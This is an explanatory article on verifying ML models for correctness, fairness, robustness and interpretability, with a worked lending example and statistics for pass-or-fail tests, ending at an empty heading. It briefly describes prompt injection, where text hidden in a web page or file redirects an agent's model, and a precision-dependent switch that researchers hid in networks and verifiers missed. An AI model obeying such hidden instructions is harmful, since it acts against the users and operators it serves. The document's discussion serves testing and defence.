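# Automated verification of fairness, security and interpretability in machine learning models

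## What it means to verify a property of a trained model

Automated verification of a machine learning model means using a program to decide whether the model has a stated property. The most familiar property is accuracy, meaning that the model's answers are right often enough. Others are fairness (people who deserve the same treatment get it), security against attack (nobody can change a decision by slightly altering the input) and interpretability (a person can understand why the model decided as it did). The field combines two older ones, software testing, in which engineers run a program on chosen inputs and inspect the results, and formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that the program cannot behave incorrectly. Research on the combination is recent and unevenly spread across these properties. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed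 144 papers, of which 93 centred on correctness and robustness and only a few on interpretability.

### The model and the software around it

A model is a function that takes an input, such as the fields of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score between 0 and 1. A training program, not a person, sets the rule that connects the two. It adjusts the numbers inside the function until the outputs fit a collection of past examples, called the training data. Most verification research concerns neural networks, in which these numbers are the weights on connections between layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons.

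Good results on the training data prove little, because a model can fit its examples without learning anything that applies to new cases. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep consulting the same test set end up fitting their models to its quirks. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, therefore call for a new test set whenever a model fails and its developers build another.

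Much of a deployed lending system is ordinary software: code that reads the application form, fills in missing fields, calls the model and sends the decision letter. Programmers can write down what each of these steps should do, and a failed test usually leads them to a faulty line. Jöckel and colleagues point out that the model itself has no complete description of correct behaviour and nothing equivalent to a faulty line. Testing the training code helps little, because flawless code can still produce a model that has learned the wrong patterns from its data. Other publications also separate the model from the software around it. *CTML* (2026), a framework for continuous testing, puts robustness and fairness tests under model quality, and integration, speed and deployment tests under the pipeline. A lender's software can pass every pipeline test while its model refuses the wrong people.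 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines "AI model" and "AI system" separately and lists test types specific to models.

### A lender's model

Suppose that a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model reads income, existing debts, years in the current job and a few dozen other fields, and returns an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.7 or more. It has held out 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B, where the groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which a decision should not depend. For all 10,000 it knows whether the applicant repaid. (Real lenders are seldom so lucky, because they observe repayment only for the people they lent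 to. The example assumes that this lender once funded everybody.)

Repayment serves here as the oracle, the testers' term for whatever supplies the correct output to compare with the model's. The lender has an oracle for accuracy in its files but none for fairness or interpretability, which is one reason teams seldom automate those tests.

The score of 0.7 is a decision threshold, which turns the model's output about one applicant into a yes or a no. An acceptance threshold turns a measurement of the whole model into a pass or a fail, as when the lender decides to deploy only if at least 90% of the held-out decisions are right. Changing the acceptance threshold can affect whether the model is deployed, but not which applicants it would approve. People do confuse the two kinds of threshold, and notation can add to the confusion. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) sensibly proposes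 that a public authority should set the acceptable failure probability and that engineers should only check whether the model meets it, but the paper uses δ both for that probability and for the confidence score at which a disturbed input counts as a failure.

### The parts of a specification

A program can check a property of a trained model only if the property is written as a precise specification, and "the model is fair" is too vague. The specification must define which inputs count, what must be true of the outputs, whether this must hold for all of those inputs or for most, and how much deviation to tolerate. If the evidence is a sample, the specification also needs a confidence level.

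Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual mathematical form. For a network $f$, an input condition $P$ and an output condition $Q$,

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

or in words: whenever an input satisfies $P$, the network's output satisfies $Q$. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, shows what this looks like in practice. Its networks advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions from five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One of the nine properties that its engineers wrote down is that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". $P$ is then a set of intervals on the five measurements, and $Q$ excludes one of five possible outputs.

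**The inputs** are hard to specify. The lender could list a permitted range for each field, but together those ranges would admit a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Nobody has a formula for the applications that real people send in, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, specifications usually cover only small regions around known examples. Verification tools also often let a yes-or-no field, such as home ownership stored as 1 or 0, take any value in between, because that reduces the computation. A tool may then report a failure at 0.4, a value that no real application could contain.

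**The condition on outputs** may concern one run of the model or several. To check that two similar people get the same decision, a verifier has to compare two runs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this kind of condition a relational specification. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, could not directly express such conditions. Version 2.0, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), was designed to remove that limit. Most proofs still concern robustness around a single input, which *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) attributes partly to the difficulty of specifying other properties.

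**All or most** depends on the property. No useful model is right about every applicant, so correctness has to be a matter of probability. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)],$$

the chance that the model's answer $h(x)$ equals the true answer $c(x)$ when $x$ comes from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of future cases. Since nobody has the future cases, testers estimate $E(h)$ by the share of held-out cases that the model gets right.

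**Tolerance and confidence** are easy to confuse. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring 99.9% confidence that a model's accuracy is at least 95%. The tolerance here is one wrong answer in twenty. The 99.9% confidence means that a model whose true accuracy is below 95% would pass the test at most once in a thousand times. The number of cases the test needs depends on these two numbers and on the model's true accuracy.

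### Proofs and samples

Formal verification gives a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a given set. For example, the set might contain every version of one application in which the stated income differs from the original by up to 2% in either direction. There are too many versions to test one at a time, but a proof covers them all. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition but breaks the output condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

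The proof does not cover inputs outside the set, such as an income that varies by 3% or the next applicant's data. Proofs also require access to the model's weights, and they can take a great deal of computation as networks grow. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, but that figure is out of date. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verification as difficult beyond a few million. A network that scores loan applications from a few dozen fields can be much smaller than that.

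Statistical verification uses sampled cases to conclude, with a stated confidence, that a failure rate or a difference lies below some limit. It works on models of any size and needs only their outputs. It can also come close to the exact answer where one can be computed. Levy and Perl report using a sampling method called RoMA to estimate how often small random disturbances cause an error in ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons. The estimates were within 1% of the exact figures and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. This is encouraging for average behaviour under random noise, but the estimates do not cover attacks, because an attacker does not choose disturbances at random.

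Sampling can easily miss rare failures. If the lender's model mishandles one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. The gap between testing and use is far wider for chatbots. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed systems that answer billions a day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compute an upper limit on the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester picks a tolerance and tests more cases until the limit falls below it. The limit's guarantee holds even if the tester checks it repeatedly and chooses when to stop, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit.

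A sample also supports conclusions only about the population it came from. If the lender starts advertising to students, its 10,000 old applications are a poor guide to the new ones, and a higher confidence level doesn't fix that. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists this dependence on the assumed distribution of inputs among the main limitations of probabilistic guarantees. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a hybrid method in which a program proves upper and lower bounds on the probability that a condition holds, but even these bounds are certain only for the assumed distribution.

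### How a verdict can be wrong

A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every specification it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true specification true. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample for ten minutes and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because a true specification has no counterexamples, but the search may miss a counterexample to a false one.

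A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the model on it and see whether the output violates the property. The VNN-COMP competition relies on this. Ladner and colleagues write that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the input condition slightly, to account for rounding, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its condition exactly.

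Rounding is a worse problem for soundness. Verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, but real computers round, and the result can depend on the precision. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and as 1 in 64-bit. Szász and colleagues hid a switch of this kind in networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network scored 98.11% at 64-bit precision and 0.11% at 32-bit, and every verifier they tried missed a switch of this type. Building such a switch takes a malicious developer, but a lender that buys its model from somebody else should still want the proof to match the precision and order of arithmetic used in production.

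Statistical tests also make more ordinary errors. A false pass accepts a model that breaks the specification, and a false fail rejects one that meets it. In a guide on measurement and conformity, ISO/IEC (2012) call the risks of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, and use the acceptance limit to balance them. Suppose the lender requires 90% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 89.5%. On 10,000 applications, the model will reach 90% by luck about one time in twenty. On the 2,000 applications from group B, a model with the same true accuracy would do so nearly one time in four. Raising the acceptance limit to 91% would make false passes very rare on the 10,000 applications, but the lender would then reject a model whose true accuracy is 90.5% about nineteen times in twenty.

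Proof tools also produce both errors. An unsound verifier gives false passes, and an incomplete one returns "unknown" for some models that have the property. If a cautious team treats "unknown" as a fail, those models become false fails.

### Five specifications for the lender

The table gives one specification for each property. The numbers are placeholders.

| Property | Specification | What would refute it |
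|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Among applicants like those in the held-out data, at least 90% of decisions match what the applicant would do (repay or default), with 95% confidence. | Too many wrong decisions in a sample. No single mistake is enough. |
| Group fairness | Among the same applicants, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by at most 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. | A gap in the sample too wide to put down to chance. |
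| Individual fairness | For every possible application, changing only the protected attribute leaves the decision the same. | One pair of applications. |
| Robustness | For at least 95% of the held-out applications, no change of up to 2% in stated income alters the decision. | More than 500 applications that each have a decision-changing edit. |
| Interpretability | For every refusal, the lender can name at most four fields such that the model still refuses however the other fields are filled in. | One refusal for which no four fields are enough. |

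The robustness specification requires that, for most applications, the decision stay the same for every income within 2% of the original. This 2% is the perturbation radius, usually written ε. The specification cannot require this for every application, because an applicant whose score is exactly 0.7 will lose the loan over a trivial change, and any model with a decision threshold has the same problem. The individual fairness specification would still pass a model that ignores the protected attribute but relies on a postcode that reveals it.

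Interpretability is the hardest property to define formally. The version in the table adapts a condition from *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), and a verifier can check it, at least for small models. But an applicant who learns that a refusal depended on income, debts, postcode and years in the job may still not understand why they were refused. Zhang and colleagues describe interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and add that a mathematical definition remains elusive. They found no consensus on the definition of fairness either, but the competing definitions of fairness are at least formulas, so a lender can choose one and compute it. Whether an applicant understands a refusal depends on the applicant, so no condition on the model's outputs alone can establish it.

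## Why accuracy is tested automatically and other properties seldom are

A real bank would probably automate testing for only the first of the lender's five specifications, correctness. The most direct evidence comes from ING, a bank with 38 million customers. In *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 of its staff about their recent machine learning projects. Seven were data scientists, and the rest included IT engineers and two advisers on model risk. ING wanted its models to be secure, fair and interpretable as well as correct, but the interviewers found automated checks only for correctness. A data scientist working on financial crime pointed out that even these checks pose a difficulty, because somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

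### What developers test in published code

Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, examined a sample of tests from each of 11 popular machine learning projects. They selected the projects from nearly 30,000 GitHub repositories, and each contained a model and had tests in Python or C++. They labelled each sampled test with the property it concerned and found 17 properties, but more than half of the tests concerned the most frequently tested fifth of these. Correctness and consistency dominated in every application area. Fairness accounted for at most 6% of the tests in any area, and security and privacy for at most 2%.

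Even these small shares overstate how much projects test for fairness, security and interpretability. Openja and colleagues counted tests for overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) under "bias and fairness". The project with the largest share of such tests, 6.3%, was DeepChem, a drug discovery toolkit that makes no decisions about people. The security tests covered things like encryption, user sessions and access to stored files, so they protect the data rather than the model's decisions. One example under interpretability measures how much each neuron contributes so that a program can shrink the network by deleting the least useful ones. Few of these tests, perhaps none, would help a lender find out whether its model treats applicants alike or whether anyone can understand why it refused a loan.

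The correctness label is also broad. It includes tests of ordinary code, such as one from Apollo, a self-driving platform, that checks whether a function evaluates a polynomial correctly.

Research papers show a similar order. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of papers up to June 2019, 38.7% concerned correctness, 26.8% robustness and security, and 12.0% fairness. Fewer than six papers dealt with interpretability. Publication counts don't measure use, since researchers can publish on a topic for years before anyone uses it at work.

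### Teams that build on language models

Newer studies mostly cover agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or opening a web page. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had tests of security or safety. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file to redirect the model) or similar attacks. These percentages count every project with at least one test of the given type, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of tests in Openja and colleagues' study.

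The 60.5% partly reflects progress on security, but many of these tests check a fixed boundary. For example, one project tests that its browser tool blocks prohibited domains and removes password fields from its record of a page. A developer can write down the exact right result for each of these tests in advance. There is no such answer for whether a cleverly worded web page can cause the model to misuse a permitted domain, and few projects test for this. Dai and colleagues' four categories of test include none for fairness or interpretability, though they were looking for controls on risky actions and may have missed other tests.

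In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied unit tests, which each check one small component, in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to components that behave the same way every time, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part in which the model plans what to do. Prompts, the written instructions to the model, appeared in about 1% of tests. Hasan and colleagues call this an inversion, because developers of older machine learning applications concentrated their testing on the model. They treat evaluation, which covers bias and safety, as separate from testing, so their figures exclude any evaluations these teams ran.

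Even correctness is hard to test automatically for language models, because their output is free text. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that a test of the form "expected equals actual" does not work when many different sentences would be acceptable answers. A developer can instead measure how similar the answer is to a reference answer, or ask another language model to grade it, but must then decide what similarity or grade counts as a pass. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, observe that tests from the user's point of view need a person to judge the result and are difficult to automate. They propose replacing the model's replies with fixed ones and checking what the rest of the program does with them, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves the model itself untested.

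Comparing a credit model with a chatbot gives better evidence about causes than the counts do. Both need to be accurate, and their developers have similar skills and similar reasons to care about accuracy. But the chatbot's developers have no list of correct outputs to compare its answers with, and they automate much less of the testing.

### What makes a property easy to automate

The lender can test accuracy with a few lines of code, because it already has the repayment records. Developers already compute accuracy during training to choose between versions of the model, so they only have to add a pass mark to turn it into an automated test.

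Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on labels in research. Of the 144 papers they surveyed, 119 dealt with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. Only one dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, although a Google Scholar search returned more results for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning. One reason they give is that labels make it easier to judge whether a test works.

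But labels are only part of the explanation. Openja and colleagues found tests of consistency and efficiency in at least 90% of the projects they studied, and neither property needs labels. A consistency test runs the same computation twice and compares the results, and an efficiency test measures how long a computation takes. Developers seem to automate a test when they can easily write down the expected result and nobody is likely to dispute it. The table applies this to the lender.

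| Property | What supplies the expected result | What the lender still has to find or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Repayment records | A pass mark |
| Consistency | An earlier run of the same model | Almost nothing |
| Efficiency | A clock | A time limit |
| Robustness | The model's own decision on the original application | Altered applications, and a limit on the alterations |
| Group fairness | The same statistic for the other group | Each applicant's group, and which statistic to compare |
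| Interpretability | Nothing that a program can consult | A definition that a program can check |

Robustness tests have an oracle of a sort, because the decision should stay the same when an attacker alters an application. The test inputs are harder to get, because the lender's files contain only the applications people sent in. The lender has to search for the alterations an attacker could use to change the decision.

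To test group fairness, the lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and it may never have asked applicants for their sex or race. If it does have the data, it must choose one of several definitions of fairness, and a model can satisfy one while violating another. That choice belongs to lawyers and managers as much as to the data scientist writing the test.

Individual fairness is easier to test. Openja and colleagues describe a method by Galhotra and colleagues that changes a sensitive attribute in an input and checks whether the output changes. This needs no repayment records or comparison between groups. Galhotra and colleagues applied it to 20 systems, 12 of them designed to be fair, and concluded that developers can easily introduce discrimination even when fairness is a design goal. A lender whose model takes the applicant's sex as an input could already run this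 test. If teams seldom run even this test, the lack of an oracle cannot be the only obstacle.

ING instead addressed interpretability by restricting which kinds of model it used. Its staff told Haakman and colleagues that regulation usually ruled out black-box models, whose inner workings nobody can follow. Such a rule is much easier to enforce than a test of whether people understand a particular model, but it is a weaker guarantee, because a weighted sum of forty overlapping fields is not a black box and can still confuse an applicant.

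### Skills, paperwork and incentives

The ING data scientist who raised the problem of acceptable errors also said that data scientists do not always have the software engineering skills to write tests. The bank's checklist for evaluating models included unit and integration tests, but several projects did not carry them out systematically. The risk specialists who reviewed the models knew the regulations but at first lacked the machine learning expertise to evaluate the models with confidence. Creating an automated fairness test requires someone who can do both jobs, or two people who talk to each other often.

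ING checked a model's compliance with regulation, ethics and the bank's own values mainly by having specialists review a description written by the team that built the model. One IT manager told the interviewers that people spent 70% of their time writing Word documents to explain that their code was compliant, though Haakman and colleagues did not measure this. They report that every new version of a model needed at least new documents and a manual audit.

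Such a process gives a team little reason to automate. If the reviewers want a document, a fairness test adds to the team's work unless the reviewers accept its output in place of some of the writing. The burden of writing could eventually lead teams to automate, and Haakman and colleagues recommend automated tools for this reason. A document can also cover matters that no test can, such as why the team chose one definition of fairness over another, but the team can't rerun it as they would a test when the model changes.

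Incentives probably matter as well, though none of these studies measured them. When the lender's model approves people who do not repay, the loss shows up in the accounts. The accounts do not show the repayments the lender missed by refusing people who would have repaid, so a manager who watches only the accounts will not learn of those mistakes. The refused applicants seldom learn that others like them got a loan.

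### How far the evidence goes

The ING study covers one bank, and its interviews are now at least six years old. The researchers found many interviewees on other interviewees' recommendations, and they report what came up in conversation. They did not observe an automated fairness test, but given these limits, that is weak evidence that ING had none. When they presented their results at ING, staff replied that the bank was spending heavily on its machine learning processes and expected to fix some of the problems.

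The lack of fairness tests in open-source code is also very weak evidence about lenders. A bank that tests its credit model for fairness uses its customers' records, which it will not publish, and in most cases it will not publish the test either. Most of the 11 projects that Openja and colleagues studied also offer little opportunity for unfair treatment. They include a music generator and a program for filing scanned documents.

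The studies provide strong evidence that tests of fairness and interpretability are rare in public code. Such tests are probably rare inside firms too, but the direct evidence for this comes from a single bank. For security, developers commonly automate checks of permissions and access but seldom automate attacks on the model. Developers also automate tests of consistency and efficiency, as they do for accuracy.

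### Why a passed accuracy test can mislead

The contrast with fairness can make automated correctness tests look better than they are. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests of 10 widely used agent systems, concentrating on the code that handles the language model's output, for example by reading a reply and calling the tool it specifies. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines of this code. Xiong and colleagues also planted small errors in it, a technique called mutation testing, and the tests caught 34% of them, with individual systems ranging from under 4% to 71%. Coverage was better where the model's output had a fixed format or few possible values and worse where it was open-ended, which fits the explanation above.

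Because of these gaps, real faults went undetected. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates tests for such code, and it found 122 bugs in the systems, 88 of them previously unknown. The developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

A high accuracy score does not rule out faulty code either. Zhang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues planted errors in Weka, a machine learning library. Of the altered versions that computed something different from the original, between 8% and 40% had statistically indistinguishable performance from it. Learning algorithms can partly compensate for mistakes in their own code, so a lender whose program mishandles one field may still see the accuracy it expected.

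The threshold for passing a test is often less firm than it looks. Results vary slightly between runs and machines, so developers allow a tolerance around the expected value. Nejadgholi and Yang, whose study Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that between 5% and 24% of the oracles in four deep learning libraries were approximate in this way, and that developers often changed them as the code evolved. Some changes will be justified, but a developer can also widen the tolerance just to make a failed test pass, and the report will show a pass whether or not the change was justified.

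The choice of measure can matter more than the tolerance. Several of the ING interviewees found it hard to pick the right metric for a model and to explain to others why it was right. Suppose that 9,200 of the lender's 10,000 past applicants repaid. A model that approves everybody is then right 92% of the time and passes a test that requires 90%, although it has learned nothing about who will repay. The lender could require the model to do better than approving everybody, or count bad loans and wrongful refusals separately. A later section discusses how to set the pass mark.

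Finally, the labels may be wrong in a way that favours one group. Suppose the lender had no repayment records and used its loan officers' past decisions as the correct answers, and the officers had wrongly refused 200 applicants from group B. A model that copied the officers exactly would score 100%, while a model that approved those 200 people and otherwise agreed with the officers would score 98%. An automated test that keeps the higher-scoring model would reject the second one.

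## How many cases a pass-or-fail test needs

A model can pass a test by luck, and this is more likely when the test is small. A tester therefore has to work out how many cases are enough, preferably before collecting them. The arithmetic is the same whether the test counts wrong decisions, decisions that flip after a small edit, or unsafe replies from a chatbot, as long as every case ends in a success or a failure.

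### Assuming that the model is unacceptable

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester tries to refute with data. To show that a model is acceptable, the tester has to assume that it is not. Take the lender's robustness specification, which allows at most 5% of applications to have a decision-changing edit, and suppose that the lender wants to show the same for future applicants. The null hypothesis is that 5% or more of their applications have such an edit. The model passes only if results as good as those observed would be very unlikely under that assumption. "Very unlikely" usually means a probability of at most 5%, which statisticians write as α, and this caps the risk of a false pass. (The tolerance in this specification happens to be 5% as well.)

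A new model should be released only if there is evidence that it is acceptable, not just because the test found no statistically significant problem. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) illustrate the difference in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, an update lowers a score by 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the harm is significant lets it through 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence that the drop is within the tolerance lets it through less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule also becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller and noisier, which gives teams an incentive to test badly.

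### The exact limit and Hoeffding's bound

Suppose the lender checks 1,000 applications and finds a decision-changing edit in 40 of them. The observed failure rate is 4%, but the model does not pass. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain 40 or fewer failures about 8% of the time, which is more than the 5% risk of a wrong pass that the lender accepts.

The same calculation can be expressed as an upper confidence limit, the highest true failure rate that the data do not rule out. The standard exact version is the Clopper–Pearson limit. For $X$ failures in $n$ independent cases, Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines the one-sided limit as the value $p_U$ that solves

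$$(1-p_U)^n+n\,p_U(1-p_U)^{n-1}+\dots+\binom{n}{X}p_U^{X}(1-p_U)^{n-X}=\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $X$ failures or fewer when the true rate is $p_U$. Statistics packages compute the limit as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $X+1$ and $n-X$. For 40 failures in 1,000 cases, the limit is about 5.2%, so the lender has not shown that the rate is below 5%. 38 failures would have been few enough to show this.

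Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that anyone can compute by hand:

$$p_U=\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. For the same data this comes to 7.9%, which is much looser. The bound holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as partial marks for a summary, and it ignores the fact that a pass-or-fail result varies less when failures are rare. It is popular because it is easy to solve for the sample size. Keeping the true rate within ε of the measured one takes $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ cases, so halving the margin quadruples the sample.

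Textbooks also teach a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. It works badly on small samples. If no case fails, for example, the standard error is zero and the formula implies that the model certainly never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. Their advice is good for reporting an accuracy, but for a release decision the exact limit seems the better choice, because it keeps the risk of a false pass at or below α whatever the true rate is. The extra caution is also small on large samples. Thulin shows that the exact two-sided interval is wider than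 the Wilson interval by only about $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points on 1,000 cases.

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent. A thousand applications from twenty brokers, each with its own way of filling in the form, usually give the lender less information than a thousand unrelated ones. A standard correction exists for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives unreliable intervals on small test sets.

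### When nothing fails

Some failures are serious enough that the limit has to be very low. Suppose the lender wants to show that its model approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants who have no income at all. If none of the $n$ cases fails, the Clopper–Pearson equation shrinks to $(1-p_U)^n=\alpha$, and therefore

$$n=\frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_U)}.$$

With $p_U=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the lender needs 2,995 such applicants and no failures. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, $p_U$ is about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without a failure, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 million cases for the same conclusion.

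The rule of three gives the smallest sample that can support the claim, but a single failure in a sample that small means the model doesn't pass, so even a good model often won't. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate the lender allows, yet it would pass a 2,995-case test only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would have to fail no more than once in about 58,000 cases. The lender could instead allow one failure and test about 4,740 applicants, but the model that fails once in 2,000 cases would still pass only 31% of the time.

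### Giving a good model a fair chance

A tester who cares about false fails has to plan for them as well. Their probability, β, means something only for a stated good failure rate, since a model barely inside the limit will fail nearly every test that controls false passes. If $p_1$ is the limit and $p_0$ is the good rate, the normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

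where $z$ is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. (The approximation is adequate here because the samples are large.) Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% risk of error each way, takes about 1,550 cases. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1,570, with at most 22 failures allowed.

By the same formula, the lender needed about 4,600 applications to tell a 4% failure rate from a 5% one, but it used 1,000. At that size, a model with a true failure rate of 4% passes only 41% of the time, so the lender was likely to reject it.

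### Stopping when the answer is clear

A test planned for 1,550 applications can stop early if 30 of the first 100 fail. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a test that takes cases one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses a good failure rate and a bad one, say 1% and 2%, and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are under the bad rate than under the good one.

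The ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, because a failure is twice as probable at a 2% failure rate as at 1%. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%. The tester rejects the model once the ratio reaches $(1-\alpha)/\beta$ and passes it once the ratio falls to $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. With 5% risks, these boundaries are 19 and 1/19. A model passes after 291 successes with no failures, and each failure adds about 68 to the number of successes it needs. Five failures in the first 56 cases are enough to reject it.

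*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives a formula for the average length of such a test. The average is about 850 cases for a model that fails 1% of the time and 680 for one that fails 2%, compared with 1,550 for a fixed-size test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer cases on average at either rate. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate an average saving of 51% for 5% risks in an idealised version of the problem. They also prove that the saving is between 36% and 75% whenever the two risks are equal. When the risks are very unequal, the saving can almost disappear.

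These are averages, and the test runs longest when the true rate lies between the two specified rates. At a true rate of 1.4%, it takes about 1,230 cases on average, and some runs go well beyond 1,550. A tester with a limited budget can set a maximum number of cases, but has to recompute the error risks because the maximum changes them.

### Tests that survive peeking

Wald's calculation assumes that the tester follows the stopping rule. In practice, people check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them. With a test of fixed size, every check gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck, and the risk of a false pass rises above 5%. Testing by betting avoids this increase. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to look for unequal treatment of groups, and explains it as a game in which a sceptic bets against the null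 hypothesis.

For the lender's 5% limit, the game could go as follows. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on every application. A success multiplies the money by about 1.03, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95\times 1.0316+0.05\times 0.4=1,$$

and at higher failure rates it is below 1. So if the model is unacceptable, the bettor cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, puts the probability that the money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ units at no more than α. The lender therefore passes the model when the money reaches 20. Because the theorem covers every moment of the game, the lender can look after each application, stop when the budget runs out or carry on after a disappointing week, and the risk of a false pass stays at or below 5%.

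These multipliers suit a model with a true failure rate of 2%, which would typically pass after about 250 applications. At a true rate of 4%, the money tends to shrink, and the model will probably never pass. A poorly chosen bet makes it harder for a good model to pass but does not raise the risk of a false pass. Chugg and colleagues adjust each bet using only the results before it.

Wald's test and the betting test are closely related, since the bettor's money in this example is a likelihood ratio comparing a rate of 2% with one of 5%, but they use different boundaries. With the good rate in the numerator, Wald's test would pass the model once the ratio reached $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 16 for α = 5% and β = 20%. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) shows that with this boundary, Ville's inequality alone guarantees only that the risk of wrongly passing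 a model is at most 6.25%. Raising the boundary to 20 lowers that limit to 5%.

Close decisions take many cases under any stopping rule. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model evaluations, warns that comparing two similar models may take almost the whole benchmark. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) report that their audits often ended without a verdict when the gap between groups was near the tolerance.

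### Comparing a new version with the old one

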